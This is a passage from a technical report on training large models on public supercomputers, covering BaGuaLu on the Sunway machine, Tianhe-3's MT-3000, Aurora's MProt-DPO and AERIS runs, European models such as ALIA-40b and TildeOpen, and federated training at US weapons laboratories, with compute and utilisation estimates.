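BaGuaLu combines expert parallelism with data parallelism. Expert parallelism requires nodes to exchange tokens in every layer, while data parallelism requires them to combine gradients only once per training step, though these gradients are very large for a model with trillions of parameters. The best balance between the two kinds of parallelism depends on how many nodes one copy of the model needs.

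Keeping all of a model's experts inside one group of 256 nodes would keep token exchange off the slow links, but a group has about 25 terabytes of memory, which was too little for the test models. The table uses 14 bytes per parameter, the minimum that Dash and colleagues gave for Frontier.

| Parameters | Sustained throughput | Share of 16-bit peak | Memory for one copy | Groups needed to hold it |
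|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.93 trillion | 1.18 EFLOP/s | 22% | 27 terabytes | 2 |
| 14.5 trillion | 1.00 EFLOP/s | 19% | 203 terabytes | 9 |
| 174 trillion | 0.23 EFLOP/s | 4% | 2,440 terabytes | 100 |

The smallest model almost fit in a single group. The largest had 96,000 experts, equal to the number of nodes in the test. If the software spread them evenly over all 375 groups, more than 99 per cent of tokens would have to leave their group to reach an expert. This probably explains much of the fall in throughput to 4 per cent of peak.

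Ma and colleagues also had to balance the load between experts. In a mixture of experts, a small part of the model called the router chooses which experts process each token. Routers tend to favour some experts, so the nodes holding the others finish early and wait. If one node received three times the average number of tokens, the rest of the machine would be idle for about two thirds of that stage. BaGuaLu therefore distributes tokens more evenly than the router would alone.

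Uneven routing does not always limit speed. On Aurora, Vooturi and colleagues repeated their scaling test of the 220-billion-parameter Mula model with every expert forced to process the same number of tokens. The efficiency curve hardly changed, so most of the efficiency loss in their runs had another cause. But they spread each layer's experts over only 12 tiles in one node, a much easier arrangement than BaGuaLu's.

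BaGuaLu also saves memory with a partitioned optimiser, which spreads the running averages over the nodes, much as in sharded data parallelism. Its mixed-precision scheme chooses the number format layer by layer. Most of the work uses fast 16-bit arithmetic, but layers that are sensitive to rounding keep a higher precision.

### What 174 trillion parameters meant

The 174-trillion-parameter model had only three layers, and almost all of its parameters were in the experts. BLOOM has 70 layers, and the model in the Frontier test had 128.

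If each of the three layers had the full 96,000 experts, each expert would have about 600 million parameters. A token that went to one expert per layer would use 1.8 billion parameters, or about 1/96,000 of the model's total. By the 6ND formula, training would take about as much compute per token as training an ordinary 1.8-billion-parameter model, which is closer in size to the small Mula models than to BLOOM.

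The training corpus was also small for such a model, with 17.5 billion tokens of images and text, or one token for every 10,000 parameters. In one pass, each expert would process about 180,000 tokens on average, roughly the length of a long novel. The pass would take about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which the machine could finish in about 14 minutes even at the low speed of 0.23 EFLOP/s. A run that short could not have trained 96,000 experts to do much that was useful.

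The throughput of the two smaller models is the more important result. At 1.18 EFLOP/s, the Sunway machine could perform all the arithmetic in BLOOM's training in less than four days if it could sustain that speed on a model worth training, which BaGuaLu did not test. Still, in early 2022 the result was a rare demonstration that a public machine without GPUs could reach such speeds on a transformer, the standard design for language models.

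### Evidence of learning and the press reports

The BaGuaLu team measured arithmetic performance and also checked that a model could learn with the system. They ran 500 training iterations on 9,600 nodes, a tenth of the number in the largest test, to examine the effect of the precision scheme. The paper includes a loss curve. These results are better evidence about stability than the ten steps on Frontier, but they cover less than 1 per cent as many steps as BLOOM's training.

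Ma and colleagues were careful to say that BaGuaLu "can train" models with 14.5 trillion parameters at over 1 EFLOP/s and "has the capability to train" models with 174 trillion. They compared the larger parameter count with the number of synapses in a human brain, but the model had neither the structure nor the abilities of a brain.

News articles misreported this capability as a finished model. The subheading of Tom's Hardware's *China Builds Brain-Scale AI Model Using ExaFLOPS Supercomputer* said that Chinese scientists had trained a model with 174 trillion parameters, and the article suggested uses from self-driving vehicles to scientific research. TweakTown's *A new supercomputer can run 'brain-scale' AI, rivaling human brains* reported that the machine had trained "an AI model dubbed bagualu", which also mistook the software for a model. The Decoder more accurately described the gigantic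 models as plans.

The team does not appear to have released any trained parameters. Tsinghua University's *BaGuaLu* web page describes the project as a system for training large models and gives the same performance figures. No capability benchmark scores are known for any of the three models.

### Language models on Tianhe hardware

There is no known published account of a later large language model trained on the Sunway machine. Recent papers describe using it for other scientific work, such as simulating flames and the steel in nuclear reactor vessels. Newer evidence comes from the MT-3000, the processor in Tianhe-3, China's other early exascale machine.

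The MT-3000 chip has 16 ordinary cores and four accelerator clusters, which software can treat as separate devices. In *LifeTrain*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models with the Llama 2 design on up to 1,024 of these clusters, the equivalent of 256 chips. Each cluster had only 20 gigabytes of memory available for training. Data moved between clusters at about 3.7 gigabytes per second, less than a sixth of the rate between Frontier's nodes.

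The team's main idea was to do work during the short waits that pipeline parallelism creates. Training software normally combines gradients, updates the parameters and fetches the new values at the end of each step. Lu and colleagues start each of these tasks as soon as a layer is ready for it. They also recompute discarded activations before the backward pass needs them. For a 32-billion-parameter model, this early recomputation mattered most, and training took a third longer without it.

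The results also confirm that tensor parallelism performs poorly over slow networks. Splitting each layer across two clusters made training about 20 per cent slower for models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. The best settings used pipeline and data parallelism and kept every layer whole.

With 1,024 clusters, the 7-billion-parameter model processed 112,791 tokens per second, or about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At that speed, a training run with as much compute as Fugaku-LLM's would take over two months. Utilisation was 29 per cent, close to that of BLOOM and Apertus, based on a peak of about 16 trillion operations per second for each cluster. Lu and colleagues give a peak of 8.1 trillion, which would make utilisation almost 60 per cent, but their measurements of matrix multiplication count a multiplication and an addition as one operation instead of the usual two.

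The longest run processed 1.028 billion tokens on 256 clusters in about ten hours, using about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. It checked whether the new schedule gave the same results as a conventional one, and the losses never differed by more than 0.081 per cent. The final loss was 1.83, far too low for a 7-billion-parameter model that had seen only a billion tokens, so the run probably started from an already trained model. The run is good evidence that the arithmetic was correct, but not that the team could pretrain a model from scratch.

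The team also ran the same work on eight Nvidia A800s, a version of the A100 made for the Chinese market. The 64 MT-3000 chips were 13 per cent faster than the best of three GPU setups, so one A800 did the work of about seven MT-3000s. Lu and colleagues tested less than a quarter of 1 per cent of Tianhe-3's roughly 110,000 chips. If every chip in the machine kept up this speed, together they would match about 15,000 A800s.

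A 70-billion-parameter model ran on as few as 24 chips, but at 233 tokens per second, a third of the speed of a single GH200 in the scaling tests for Apertus. With 48 pipeline stages and only 16 micro-batches, the idle time would be almost three times the working time by the formula. The test showed that the model fitted in memory, but a practical run would need many more micro-batches.

*Bandwidth-Aware LLM Inference on Heterogeneous Many-Core Supercomputers* (2026) deals with running trained language models on a Tianhe system. Running a model takes far less computing than training it.

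### What outsiders know about China's machines

Neither OceanLight nor Tianhe-3 has ever appeared on the TOP500 list. In 2022, TOP500 co-founder Jack Dongarra told the South China Morning Post (*No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*) that the project had not received benchmark results for either machine. He has also said that Chinese researchers told him they were not allowed to submit results, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*. That article says China stopped submitting its fastest systems around 2021, after the United States put Chinese supercomputing organisations on its trade blacklist. The Express Tribune (2026) says China stopped submitting systems in 2023.

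China's own ranking also omits the exascale machines, Data Center Dynamics reported. Outsiders therefore rely mostly on hardware descriptions in scientific papers, which do not always agree. On the Sunway machine, BaGuaLu used 96,000 nodes, while the flame simulation paper lists 102,400 and *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (2026) lists 107,520. The figures could reflect different stages of construction or different counts of available nodes. The 2026 paper also lists more than 110,000 nodes and a 64-bit peak of 1.6 EFLOP/s for Tianhe-3, but reaching that peak would take almost 140,000 nodes at the 11.5 trillion operations per second it gives for each processor.

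A TOP500 entry would settle some of these questions but would not show what the machines are used for. Researchers publish only what they want others to see and are allowed to publish, so the lack of a documented language model on the Sunway since 2022 is weak evidence that nobody has trained one there. It is easier to argue this from the hardware, because a Chinese developer with access to modern GPUs would have little reason to rewrite its software for a much slower chip, although export controls restrict that access.

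China returned to the TOP500 list in June 2026 with LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, which took first place with 2.198 EFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic. Fortune (2026) counts it as one of five publicly verified exascale computers. It uses only conventional processors. On the HPL-MxP benchmark, which mixes 64-bit with lower-precision arithmetic, it came fourth with 7.92 EFLOP/s, behind El Capitan (16.7), Aurora (11.6) and Frontier (11.4), according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). The November list added no other large Chinese system, according to TOP500 (2026).

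LineShine may not fit the definition of a public supercomputer. It is in a national centre, but Tom's Hardware mentions reports that its builders used no public money.

Researchers have already used LineShine for a very large training test, though not with a language model. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of a mixture-of-experts model that predicts the forces between atoms. The model has 11.5 billion parameters, of which 2.9 billion are active. Training reached 1.2 EFLOP/s on LineShine, or 24 per cent of its 32-bit peak, and 1.0 EFLOP/s on a second Chinese exascale system with about 45,000 GPU-type accelerators.

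This kind of model is harder to train than a language model in some ways. Force is the derivative of energy with respect to an atom's position, so the software has to differentiate the model once to find the forces and again to find how the parameters should change. The model also needs 32-bit precision for stable simulations. A language model needs neither the extra differentiation nor 32-bit precision, so it might run faster on the same hardware. The tests show that at least two Chinese machines besides OceanLight can run one training job across the whole system.

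### MProt-DPO on Aurora

The two best-known training tests on Aurora also come from the sciences. MProt-DPO, a system for designing proteins, is the closer of the two to a language model. Researchers train it on protein sequences, in which letters stand for amino acids, and on written descriptions of what the proteins do. They then adjust it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which is also used to make chatbots more helpful. DPO trains a model on pairs of outputs, one better than the other, and for MProt-DPO researchers use experiments and simulations to determine which protein is better.

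Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *MProt-DPO* reports more than 1 EFLOP/s of sustained performance on each of five machines: Aurora, Frontier, Alps, Italy's Leonardo and an Nvidia system. Dharuman, Hippe and colleagues (2025) give 4.11 EFLOP/s for a 3.5-billion-parameter model in *MProt-DPO*, a presentation about the Aurora runs. Each GPU tile delivered 107 trillion operations per second. Dividing the total by this speed gives about 38,400 tiles, which matches the number of processes they mention, so the run used about 30 per cent of Aurora.

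MProt-DPO used Megatron-DeepSpeed, as did the AuroraGPT team. A 3.5-billion-parameter model takes about 49 gigabytes during training and fits on one 64-gigabyte tile, so the final runs needed no tensor or pipeline parallelism. The result is therefore a good guide to how fast Aurora can train small language models. A model too large for one tile would need the extra communication that MProt-DPO avoided.

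Even starting a program on so many tiles was difficult. A Python environment can contain tens of thousands of small files, and opening 30,000 of them from every process generated more than 900 million requests to the shared file system, enough to stall it for all users. The team packed the environment into one bundle and sent it to the nodes over the network. Every process also contacts a single server when PyTorch starts, so they had to modify that procedure and raise the operating system's limit on connections.

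The team also needed a different method to combine the gradients. A ring all-reduce, like the one on Fugaku, takes about twice as many successive steps as there are processes. With 38,400 processes, that is almost 77,000 steps, and their small delays add up. The team switched to Rabenseifner's algorithm, which exchanges data between pairs of processes at increasing distances and needs only about 30 steps. All of this work is directly useful for language models.

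### AERIS and its 10 EFLOP/s

Hatanpää, Ku and colleagues (2025), in *AERIS*, trained their weather model on four decades of global records. Each sample describes the atmosphere at one moment on a grid of 720 × 1,440 points. The model is a diffusion model, which learns to recover data mixed with random noise. To make a forecast, it starts from noise and the current weather and predicts the change over the next 6 or 24 hours. Different noise produces different forecasts, and their spread indicates how uncertain the prediction is.

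The version with 40 billion parameters sustained 10.21 EFLOP/s on 10,080 nodes (120,960 tiles) over the whole training loop, including loading data and combining gradients. Without combining gradients and updating parameters, it ran at 11.21 EFLOP/s. The operation count comes from a formula based on the model's design, as is usual for language models.

A rough calculation supports the team's figure. AERIS treats each grid point much as a language model treats a token, so one sample has about 1.04 million tokens. By the 6ND formula, training on one sample takes 2.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. At the reported 50 samples per second, that comes to 12 EFLOP/s, about a fifth more than the team's own count.

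Utilisation depends on which peak is used. Hatanpää and colleagues report 38.4 per cent for AERIS, based on a 16-bit peak of about 220 trillion operations per second for each tile. Intel's nominal peak for the chip is almost twice as high, and by that measure AERIS reached about 20 per cent and MProt-DPO about 26 per cent. These lower percentages are the right ones to compare with figures from Nvidia machines if those also use the nominal peak.

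From the measured speed, the team projected that the 40-billion-parameter model would finish training on 3 million samples in about 15 hours. Such a run would use about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, more than BLOOM's entire training. The team also ran a 26-billion-parameter version on 1,008 nodes of LUMI in Finland, at 0.54 EFLOP/s.

### What carries over to language models

AERIS is a transformer whose layers use several features of Meta's Llama 3. As with Llama 3, most of the computation is multiplying large matrices in bfloat16. The test shows that Aurora's chips, power supply and communication software can support this kind of calculation across almost the whole machine. It is much better evidence of this than a benchmark such as HPL-MxP, which solves equations rather than training a model.

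The method that let AERIS use so many tiles is harder to transfer to language models. In a transformer, a step called attention compares tokens with one another. AERIS compares each grid point only with others in the same window of 30 × 30 or 60 × 60 points, and it shifts the windows from layer to layer so that information can spread across the globe. The calculations for each window are independent, so the software can assign different windows to different nodes. In the final test, 36 nodes shared the windows in each of 20 pipeline stages, so one copy of the model occupied 720 nodes and Aurora held 14 copies. A standard language model compares each token with all the earlier ones in its text, so its attention calculations do not divide into independent windows.

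The batch sizes differ even more. AERIS processed 1,960 samples per update, or 2 billion tokens, more than 100 times the 16-million-token limit used in the Frontier estimates. Because the batch was so large, each update took about 39 seconds. The gap between the two speeds suggests that about 3.5 seconds of this was spent combining gradients and adjusting parameters.

A 40-billion-parameter language model with a batch of 16 million tokens would need only 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per update. All of Aurora could do that in less than 0.4 seconds at the AERIS speed. If the gradient exchange still took 3.5 seconds, it would take up about nine tenths of the machine's time. Better software could shorten some of the exchange or overlap it with computation, but the speed would still be far below 10 EFLOP/s. A larger model would make better use of the machine because it needs more arithmetic per token. With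 a trillion parameters, the computation for the same batch would take over nine seconds, though the model would also have to be split into more pieces.

MProt-DPO had the same problem to a lesser degree. With a copy of the model on each tile and one 1,024-token sequence per copy, the batch would be at least 39 million tokens.

In Hatanpää and colleagues' tests, training ran less efficiently when there was less work to share among the nodes. Their 80-billion-parameter model used only 260 samples per update on 8,320 nodes and sustained 5.27 EFLOP/s, about half the record. Spreading a batch of 140 samples over four times as many nodes made training only 2.4 to 2.6 times as fast. Even 140 samples contain about 145 million tokens, nine times the largest batch for a language model on Dash and colleagues' list.

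The largest documented language-model test on Aurora is still the one by Vooturi and colleagues, which used a tenth as many tiles as AERIS and also let the batch grow. Most of its efficiency loss had appeared by about 1,500 tiles.

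## Other language models trained on public machines

Tests across a whole machine are rare, but many teams have trained language models on part of a public supercomputer. Most of the documented cases since 2024 are European. The European Union and its member states jointly own several large machines through a body called EuroHPC, and many governments want models that handle their own languages well. The table lists eight finished models that were trained from scratch and have public parameter and token counts.

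| Model | Machine | Released | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (6ND) | Chips | Share of machine's GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poro 34B | LUMI, Finland | 2024 | 34 billion | 1 trillion | 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 512 MI250X | 4% |
| Salamandra 2B | MareNostrum 5, Spain | 2024 | 2.3 billion | 12.9 trillion | 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 256 H100 | 6% |
| Salamandra 7B | MareNostrum 5, Spain | 2024 | 7.8 billion | 12.9 trillion | 6.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 512 H100 | 11% |
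| Lucie 7B | Jean Zay, France | 2025 | 7 billion | 2.3 trillion | 9.7 × 10²² FLOP | about 260 H100 on average | 18% of the H100 section |
| ALIA-40b | MareNostrum 5, Spain | 2025 | 40.4 billion | 9.4 trillion | 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 512 to 2,048 H100 | 11–46% |
| TildeOpen | LUMI, Finland | 2025 | 30 billion | 2 trillion | 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 768 MI250X | 6% |
| EuroLLM-22B | MareNostrum 5, Spain | 2025 | 22.6 billion | 4 trillion | 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP | – | – |
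| Prelude 9B | Leonardo, Italy | 2026 | 9.1 billion | 10 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 1,024 A100 | 7% |

Training six of the eight models took between 1.7 × 10²³ and 6.0 × 10²³ FLOP each, roughly half to one and a half times BLOOM's compute. The eight together took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than Apertus alone and about 1 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The largest, ALIA-40b, reached 23 per cent of the European threshold for systemic risk.

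The compute used in the largest documented run on a public machine grew from 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP for BLOOM in 2022 to 6.3 × 10²⁴ for Apertus in 2025, or about 2.5-fold a year. If the leading runs grew fivefold a year, the rate given by Epoch AI, the gap widened about eightfold over those three years. The table shows no sign that public projects caught up in 2026. The newest model, Prelude 9B, came out on 3 December 2026, according to KIberblick's *Prelude 9B* (2026), and used less than a tenth of Apertus's compute.

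Developers have increased the amount of training text much more than the size of the models. Poro was trained on 29 tokens per parameter and Prelude on about 1,100. A small model takes less compute to run. It also fits on fewer GPUs during training, which makes it easier to distribute across a shared machine.

### What a list of published models leaves out

The table depends on what teams choose to publish. European projects usually have to acknowledge the machine they used, so they are easy to find. The table has no Chinese models, but this is weak evidence about what China's national centres have done, for the same reasons as with the Sunway machine. Weapons laboratories publish little about work on their classified systems. Teams also rarely report failed runs, so the table makes training on a shared machine look more reliable than it is.

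The list probably omits many small models but few large ones. On a machine open to science, a training run the size of Apertus takes thousands of GPUs away from other users for months, and the centre has a strong incentive to publicize the result. An undisclosed large run is more plausible on a classified machine.

Adding the many smaller models would not change the range much. OpenEuroLLM's *Release of 38 Monolingual 2.15B LLMs Trained on HPLT v2* (2025) describes 38 models for different languages, each trained on LUMI with 100 billion tokens. Together they took about 4.9 × 10²² FLOP, half as much as Lucie. *MiniLingua* (2025) describes another small European model that used LUMI, and Helmholtz's *Multilingual and Open Source* (2024) reports that the German project OpenGPT-X trained Teuken-7B on JUWELS in Jülich. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), a study of pretraining on historical text,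 used the British machine Isambard-AI. Researchers have also spent more than half a million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI training a multilingual model from scratch, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*.

GPU-hours alone can be a poor guide to how much compute a training run used. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports 574,564 H100 hours over about three months, roughly 5 per cent of what Jean Zay's H100 section offers in a year. Dividing the model's compute by those hours gives about 47 trillion useful operations per second per GPU, or 5 per cent of the chip's peak. Apertus reached 31 per cent on similar chips. Either Lucie's software was slow, or the hours include much more than the final run. An estimate of Lucie's compute based only on hours and typical utilisation would be about six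 times too high.

### OpenEuroLLM and the next European models

OpenEuroLLM, an EU-funded consortium, built *Prelude 9B* to cover 36 languages, although about 80 per cent of its training text is English. The developers trained it on 256 of Leonardo's nodes in batches of about 8.4 million tokens. They released the data, software, training logs and intermediate checkpoints, as the Apertus team did. KIberblick notes that the model cannot yet hold a conversation and that a dialogue version should follow within weeks.

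The consortium has far more computing time than Prelude needed. OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced over 10 million GPU-hours on LUMI, Leonardo, MareNostrum 5 and JUPITER, Germany's new exascale machine. That is more than the recorded total for Apertus, but it is spread across four machines with very different chips and also has to cover experiments. OpenEuroLLM (2026) reports training a series of 2-billion-parameter models on 4 trillion tokens each, just to find out how much text in each language a larger model should get. Each model took about 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, more than Fugaku-LLM. The project's website, *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe*, also has a chapter on a 32-billion-parameter run, but Prelude was the first model the consortium officially released.

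The EuroLLM team has a grant of 2 million GPU-hours on JUPITER, starting in 2026, to add speech, images and video to its models, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty*. JUPITER has the same GH200 chips as Alps. At the Apertus run's speed per GPU, the grant would provide about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly the same as ALIA-40b took. Even if the team used the whole grant on one model, the run would take only about a third as much compute as Apertus.

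### ALIA-40b, the largest run in the table

The Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained ALIA-40b on its own supercomputer, MareNostrum 5. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, announced the model in January 2025 as part of a national programme for AI in Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *ALIA, Europe's first public, open and multilingual AI infrastructure* (2025) describes the programme as entirely publicly funded. The training text covers 35 European languages. The developers doubled the weight of Spain's languages and halved the weight of English and computer code.

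The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes how the centre trained a 40-billion-parameter model and two smaller ones on MareNostrum 5. The machine has 1,120 GPU nodes, each with four H100s, whereas many company servers have eight GPUs. Each H100 has 64 gigabytes of memory instead of the usual 80. The team kept tensor parallelism inside a node, so they could split each layer across at most four GPUs. The 40-billion-parameter model did not fit on four, so they added a second pipeline stage on another node, which brought each copy of the model to eight GPUs.

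The team kept the batch at 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 4 million tokens, which limited the gain from extra GPUs. With 512 GPUs, there are 64 copies of the model, and each processes 16 sequences per step. With two pipeline stages, the GPUs are idle for (2 − 1)/16 of the working time, or 6 per cent. With 2,048 GPUs, there are 256 copies, each processing only four sequences, and the idle time rises to 25 per cent. Four times as many GPUs would make training about 3.4 times as fast, before any loss from communication. A trillion-parameter run on all of Frontier would face a more severe form of this problem.

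The number of GPUs depended on what other projects needed. The 40-billion-parameter run switched between 2,048 and 512 GPUs, and the 7-billion-parameter run sometimes dropped from 512 to 256. Hugging Face's *ALIA-40b Model Card* also lists 1,024 GPUs for the larger model. Training began before MareNostrum 5 was in regular service, and during that period faulty GPUs, maintenance and performance tests interrupted it. Later, every new job had to wait in the queue until enough nodes were free. Most interruptions came from hardware, because the team had fixed the software faults in earlier tests. The team copied the training data into each node's memory to avoid slow reads from the shared disks.

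The team estimated that the 40-billion-parameter ALIA-40b, trained on a changing number of GPUs, would need about 215 days of effective training time. Salamandra 7B took 49 days, at a rate of at least 277 trillion useful operations per second per GPU, or 28 per cent of a standard H100's peak. At that speed, ALIA-40b would have taken about 46 days on 2,048 GPUs and about 185 days on 512. The run must therefore have spent most of its time on far fewer than 2,048 GPUs, or been much less efficient than Salamandra 7B's.

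The 215 days did not include waiting or repairs. By January 2025, the model had been in training for more than eight months and had processed 6.9 trillion tokens. At the estimated pace, processing that many tokens should have taken about 165 days. If the estimate was right, the project lost at least a third of the calendar time to queues, failures and maintenance.

A long run also gave the developers time to improve the data. They trained the model for 1.6 passes through a first collection of 2.4 trillion tokens. They then replaced part of the web text with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and trained for two passes on the new mixture of 2.68 trillion tokens. They also had to stabilise the start of the run, so for the first 20,000 steps they limited the gradient to less than a third of the usual maximum to keep one bad batch from changing the parameters too much. They then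 relaxed the limit gradually.

### TildeOpen, a company's model on LUMI

Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, trained a 30-billion-parameter model on LUMI, a EuroHPC machine in Finland. The European Commission supported the project, according to LUMI. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for 34 European languages, designed mainly for those that larger developers neglect, such as Latvian, Lithuanian and Estonian.

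LUMI has the same MI250X cards as Frontier. Each node has four cards (eight GPUs) and 512 gigabytes of GPU memory. At 14 bytes per parameter, a 30-billion-parameter model needs at least 420 gigabytes. The Tilde team split every layer across eight GPUs, so a copy of the model could fit inside one node and the run needed no pipeline stages. The team ran 192 copies on 768 cards. Loss spikes were frequent, so the team lowered the learning rate.

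The training took approximately 1.5 million GPU-hours. If these are hours per card, which is how LUMI normally counts them, the run lasted about 81 days, and each card delivered about 67 trillion useful operations per second, or 17 per cent of its peak. Results from Poro, another model trained on LUMI, make this plausible. *Poro 34B and the Blessing of Multilinguality* (Luukkonen, Burdge and colleagues, 2024) reports 174,378 tokens per second on 512 cards, which is 18 per cent of peak by the 6ND formula. At that speed, Poro's trillion tokens would take about 66 days. The paper's own figure for operations per second is 40 per cent higher than the formula gives, mostly because it includes recomputed activations, as BLOOM's did.

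Tilde's main difficulty was a shortage of text in the smaller languages. The collection had 397 billion tokens of English but fewer than 10 billion of Latvian. The developers repeated the scarcer text up to about two and a half times. For the first 7.5 per cent of the run and the last 25 per cent, they trained the model on roughly equal amounts of each language. In between, they kept the mixture closer to the collection's natural proportions, so that the model could use the much larger supply of English, German and French.

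| Test | TildeOpen | ALIA-40b |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar (MultiBLiMP) | 99.0% | 96.7% |
| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | 84.7% | 76.8% |
| National school exams (Exams) | 66.6% | 62.7% |
| Science questions (ARC) | 65.3% | 65.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 59.9% | 60.7% |

TildeOpen matched or beat ALIA-40b on most of these tests with about a sixth of the training compute, which shows that a company with a modest share of a public machine can compete with a national programme in the languages the company specialises in. Tilde ran the comparison itself and mostly tested languages it had designed the model for, so the results do not show that TildeOpen is better in Spanish.

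EuroLLM-22B, another model from the table, is further evidence that the later stages of training matter. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) reports that the instruction-following version beat Apertus 70B on eight of ten English tests, though its pretraining took only about a twelfth as much compute. Before instruction training, Apertus was ahead. CentraleSupélec's *Release of EuroLLM-22B, a large, fully open-source language model, trained in Europe* identifies MareNostrum 5 as the machine used for training.

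### Other companies on public machines

The Finnish company Silo AI used public hardware to develop Poro with the University of Turku. Lingua Custodia trained its Dragon LLM models on Leonardo and JUPITER, according to a presentation published by Regione Emilia-Romagna.

In Britain, companies can receive up to 1 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI through a £500 million government fund, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the government gave 500,000 GPU-hours to Cosine, a London start-up that makes coding models. In return, the fund's investment arm has an option to take part in Cosine's next funding round, a condition that most European research grants don't carry.

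Cosine plans a model with many more parameters than Tilde's. FinTech Global's *Cosine builds UK’s first sovereign frontier AI model* (2026) reports that the company will train its model, Lumen Sovereign, entirely on Isambard-AI and aims to have it ready for use by the end of 2026. The roadmap in Cosine's *The Sovereign Frontier Model* includes an intermediate version that would have 1 trillion parameters and use 49.2 billion of them for each token.

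The allocation is small for such a model. Isambard-AI has GH200 chips, and at the speed of the Apertus run, 500,000 hours would give about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is enough to train 49.2 billion active parameters on about 1.9 trillion tokens, an eighth of what Apertus and Kimi K2 were trained on. Cosine's roadmap accounts for this by adding experts to a smaller model and continuing its pretraining, instead of training the trillion parameters from scratch.

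### Publicly funded models on company machines

The table excludes some government-funded models because their developers trained them on commercial clouds. The best-known Japanese example is LLM-jp 172B, from a research group led by the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo. The institute's *Full-Scratch Learning of a Large Language Model with Approximately 172 billion Parameters* reports that pretraining used Google Cloud Japan for the first 0.4 trillion tokens and the Japanese company SAKURA Internet for the next 0.3 trillion. Two ministries paid for the computing.

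The group used public machines only for preparatory work. It had earlier trained a 13-billion-parameter model on mdx, a platform run by nine universities and two research institutes, and had done a trial run of a 175-billion-parameter model on ABCI. The preview version of the 172-billion-parameter model had been trained on a third of the planned 2.1 trillion tokens. Training on the full 2.1 trillion would take 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as ALIA-40b, so wrongly counting it as a public-machine run would add a second model near the top of the list.

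Germany had a similar project in 2026, Soofi S. The economics ministry funded it, and most of the developers came from public research institutes, but they trained it on Deutsche Telekom's new cloud in Munich. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture of experts with 31.6 billion parameters, of which 3.2 billion are active, trained on about 27 trillion tokens. Training took 5.1 × 10²³ FLOP, close to Prelude's total.

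Training Soofi S took 253,000 GPU-hours between 24 March and 13 May on up to 512 Nvidia B200s, a newer chip than any in the table. In the developers' own tests, the model outscored Apertus 70B in both English and German with about a twelfth of the compute. It was trained on a commercial cloud, which shows that a government can train a model of this size without owning a supercomputer, so a count of public machines misses part of what governments can do with AI.

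### Continued pretraining and the three-laboratory test

News reports and press releases often use the word "trained" for projects that started with somebody else's finished model. This continued pretraining, also used for Apertus 1.5, usually adds a language or a specialist subject and takes far fewer tokens than pretraining from scratch. Bangor University's *Reaching Across the Isles* (2025) introduces UK-LLM, a model for Welsh and English, as "trained on the Isambard-AI supercomputer", although the model builds on Nvidia's Nemotron. *Small Languages, Big Models* (2024) describes similar work on LUMI for Norwegian and other languages of Norway.

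The three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, hold documents that no commercial model has been trained on and that they cannot easily share even with one another. *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) describes their test of federated learning, in which they continued pretraining Meta's Llama models without putting the documents in one place. Each laboratory trains its own copy of the model on its own text. All three periodically send their parameters to a server, which averages them and returns the result for the next round of training.

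The laboratories exchanged parameters only eight times in the whole run, whereas ordinary data parallelism combines gradients at every step. Such infrequent communication is practical over an ordinary connection between distant sites, but the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and averaging very different copies can give a worse model than training on all the text together.

To measure this effect, the team used public text that they could also train on in one place. They took about 2 billion tokens of scientific papers published after the Llama models' training data ended, divided them into three parts and trained on them twice. The table gives the training times. The federated times include some waiting in queues.

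| Model | All text in one place | Sandia's third only | Federated, three sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 20 hours | 7 hours | 11 hours |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 45 hours | 15 hours | 28 hours |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 38 hours | 12 hours | not finished |

The largest model ran on 64 AMD MI300A chips, so it took less time than the 8-billion-parameter model on four H100s. With perfect coordination, the federated runs would have taken about as long as training on one third of the text. The 8-billion-parameter model took 13 hours longer than that because of exchanges, waits for other sites and queues. Carlson also reports that the federated training software had trouble handling such large files and ran on login nodes, which have little memory and serve many other users.

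Training the 70-billion-parameter model for two passes through 2 billion tokens takes about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train Poro. Meta had pretrained the same model on about 15 trillion tokens. The laboratories' 64 chips would need about 16 years to repeat that pretraining at the same speed.

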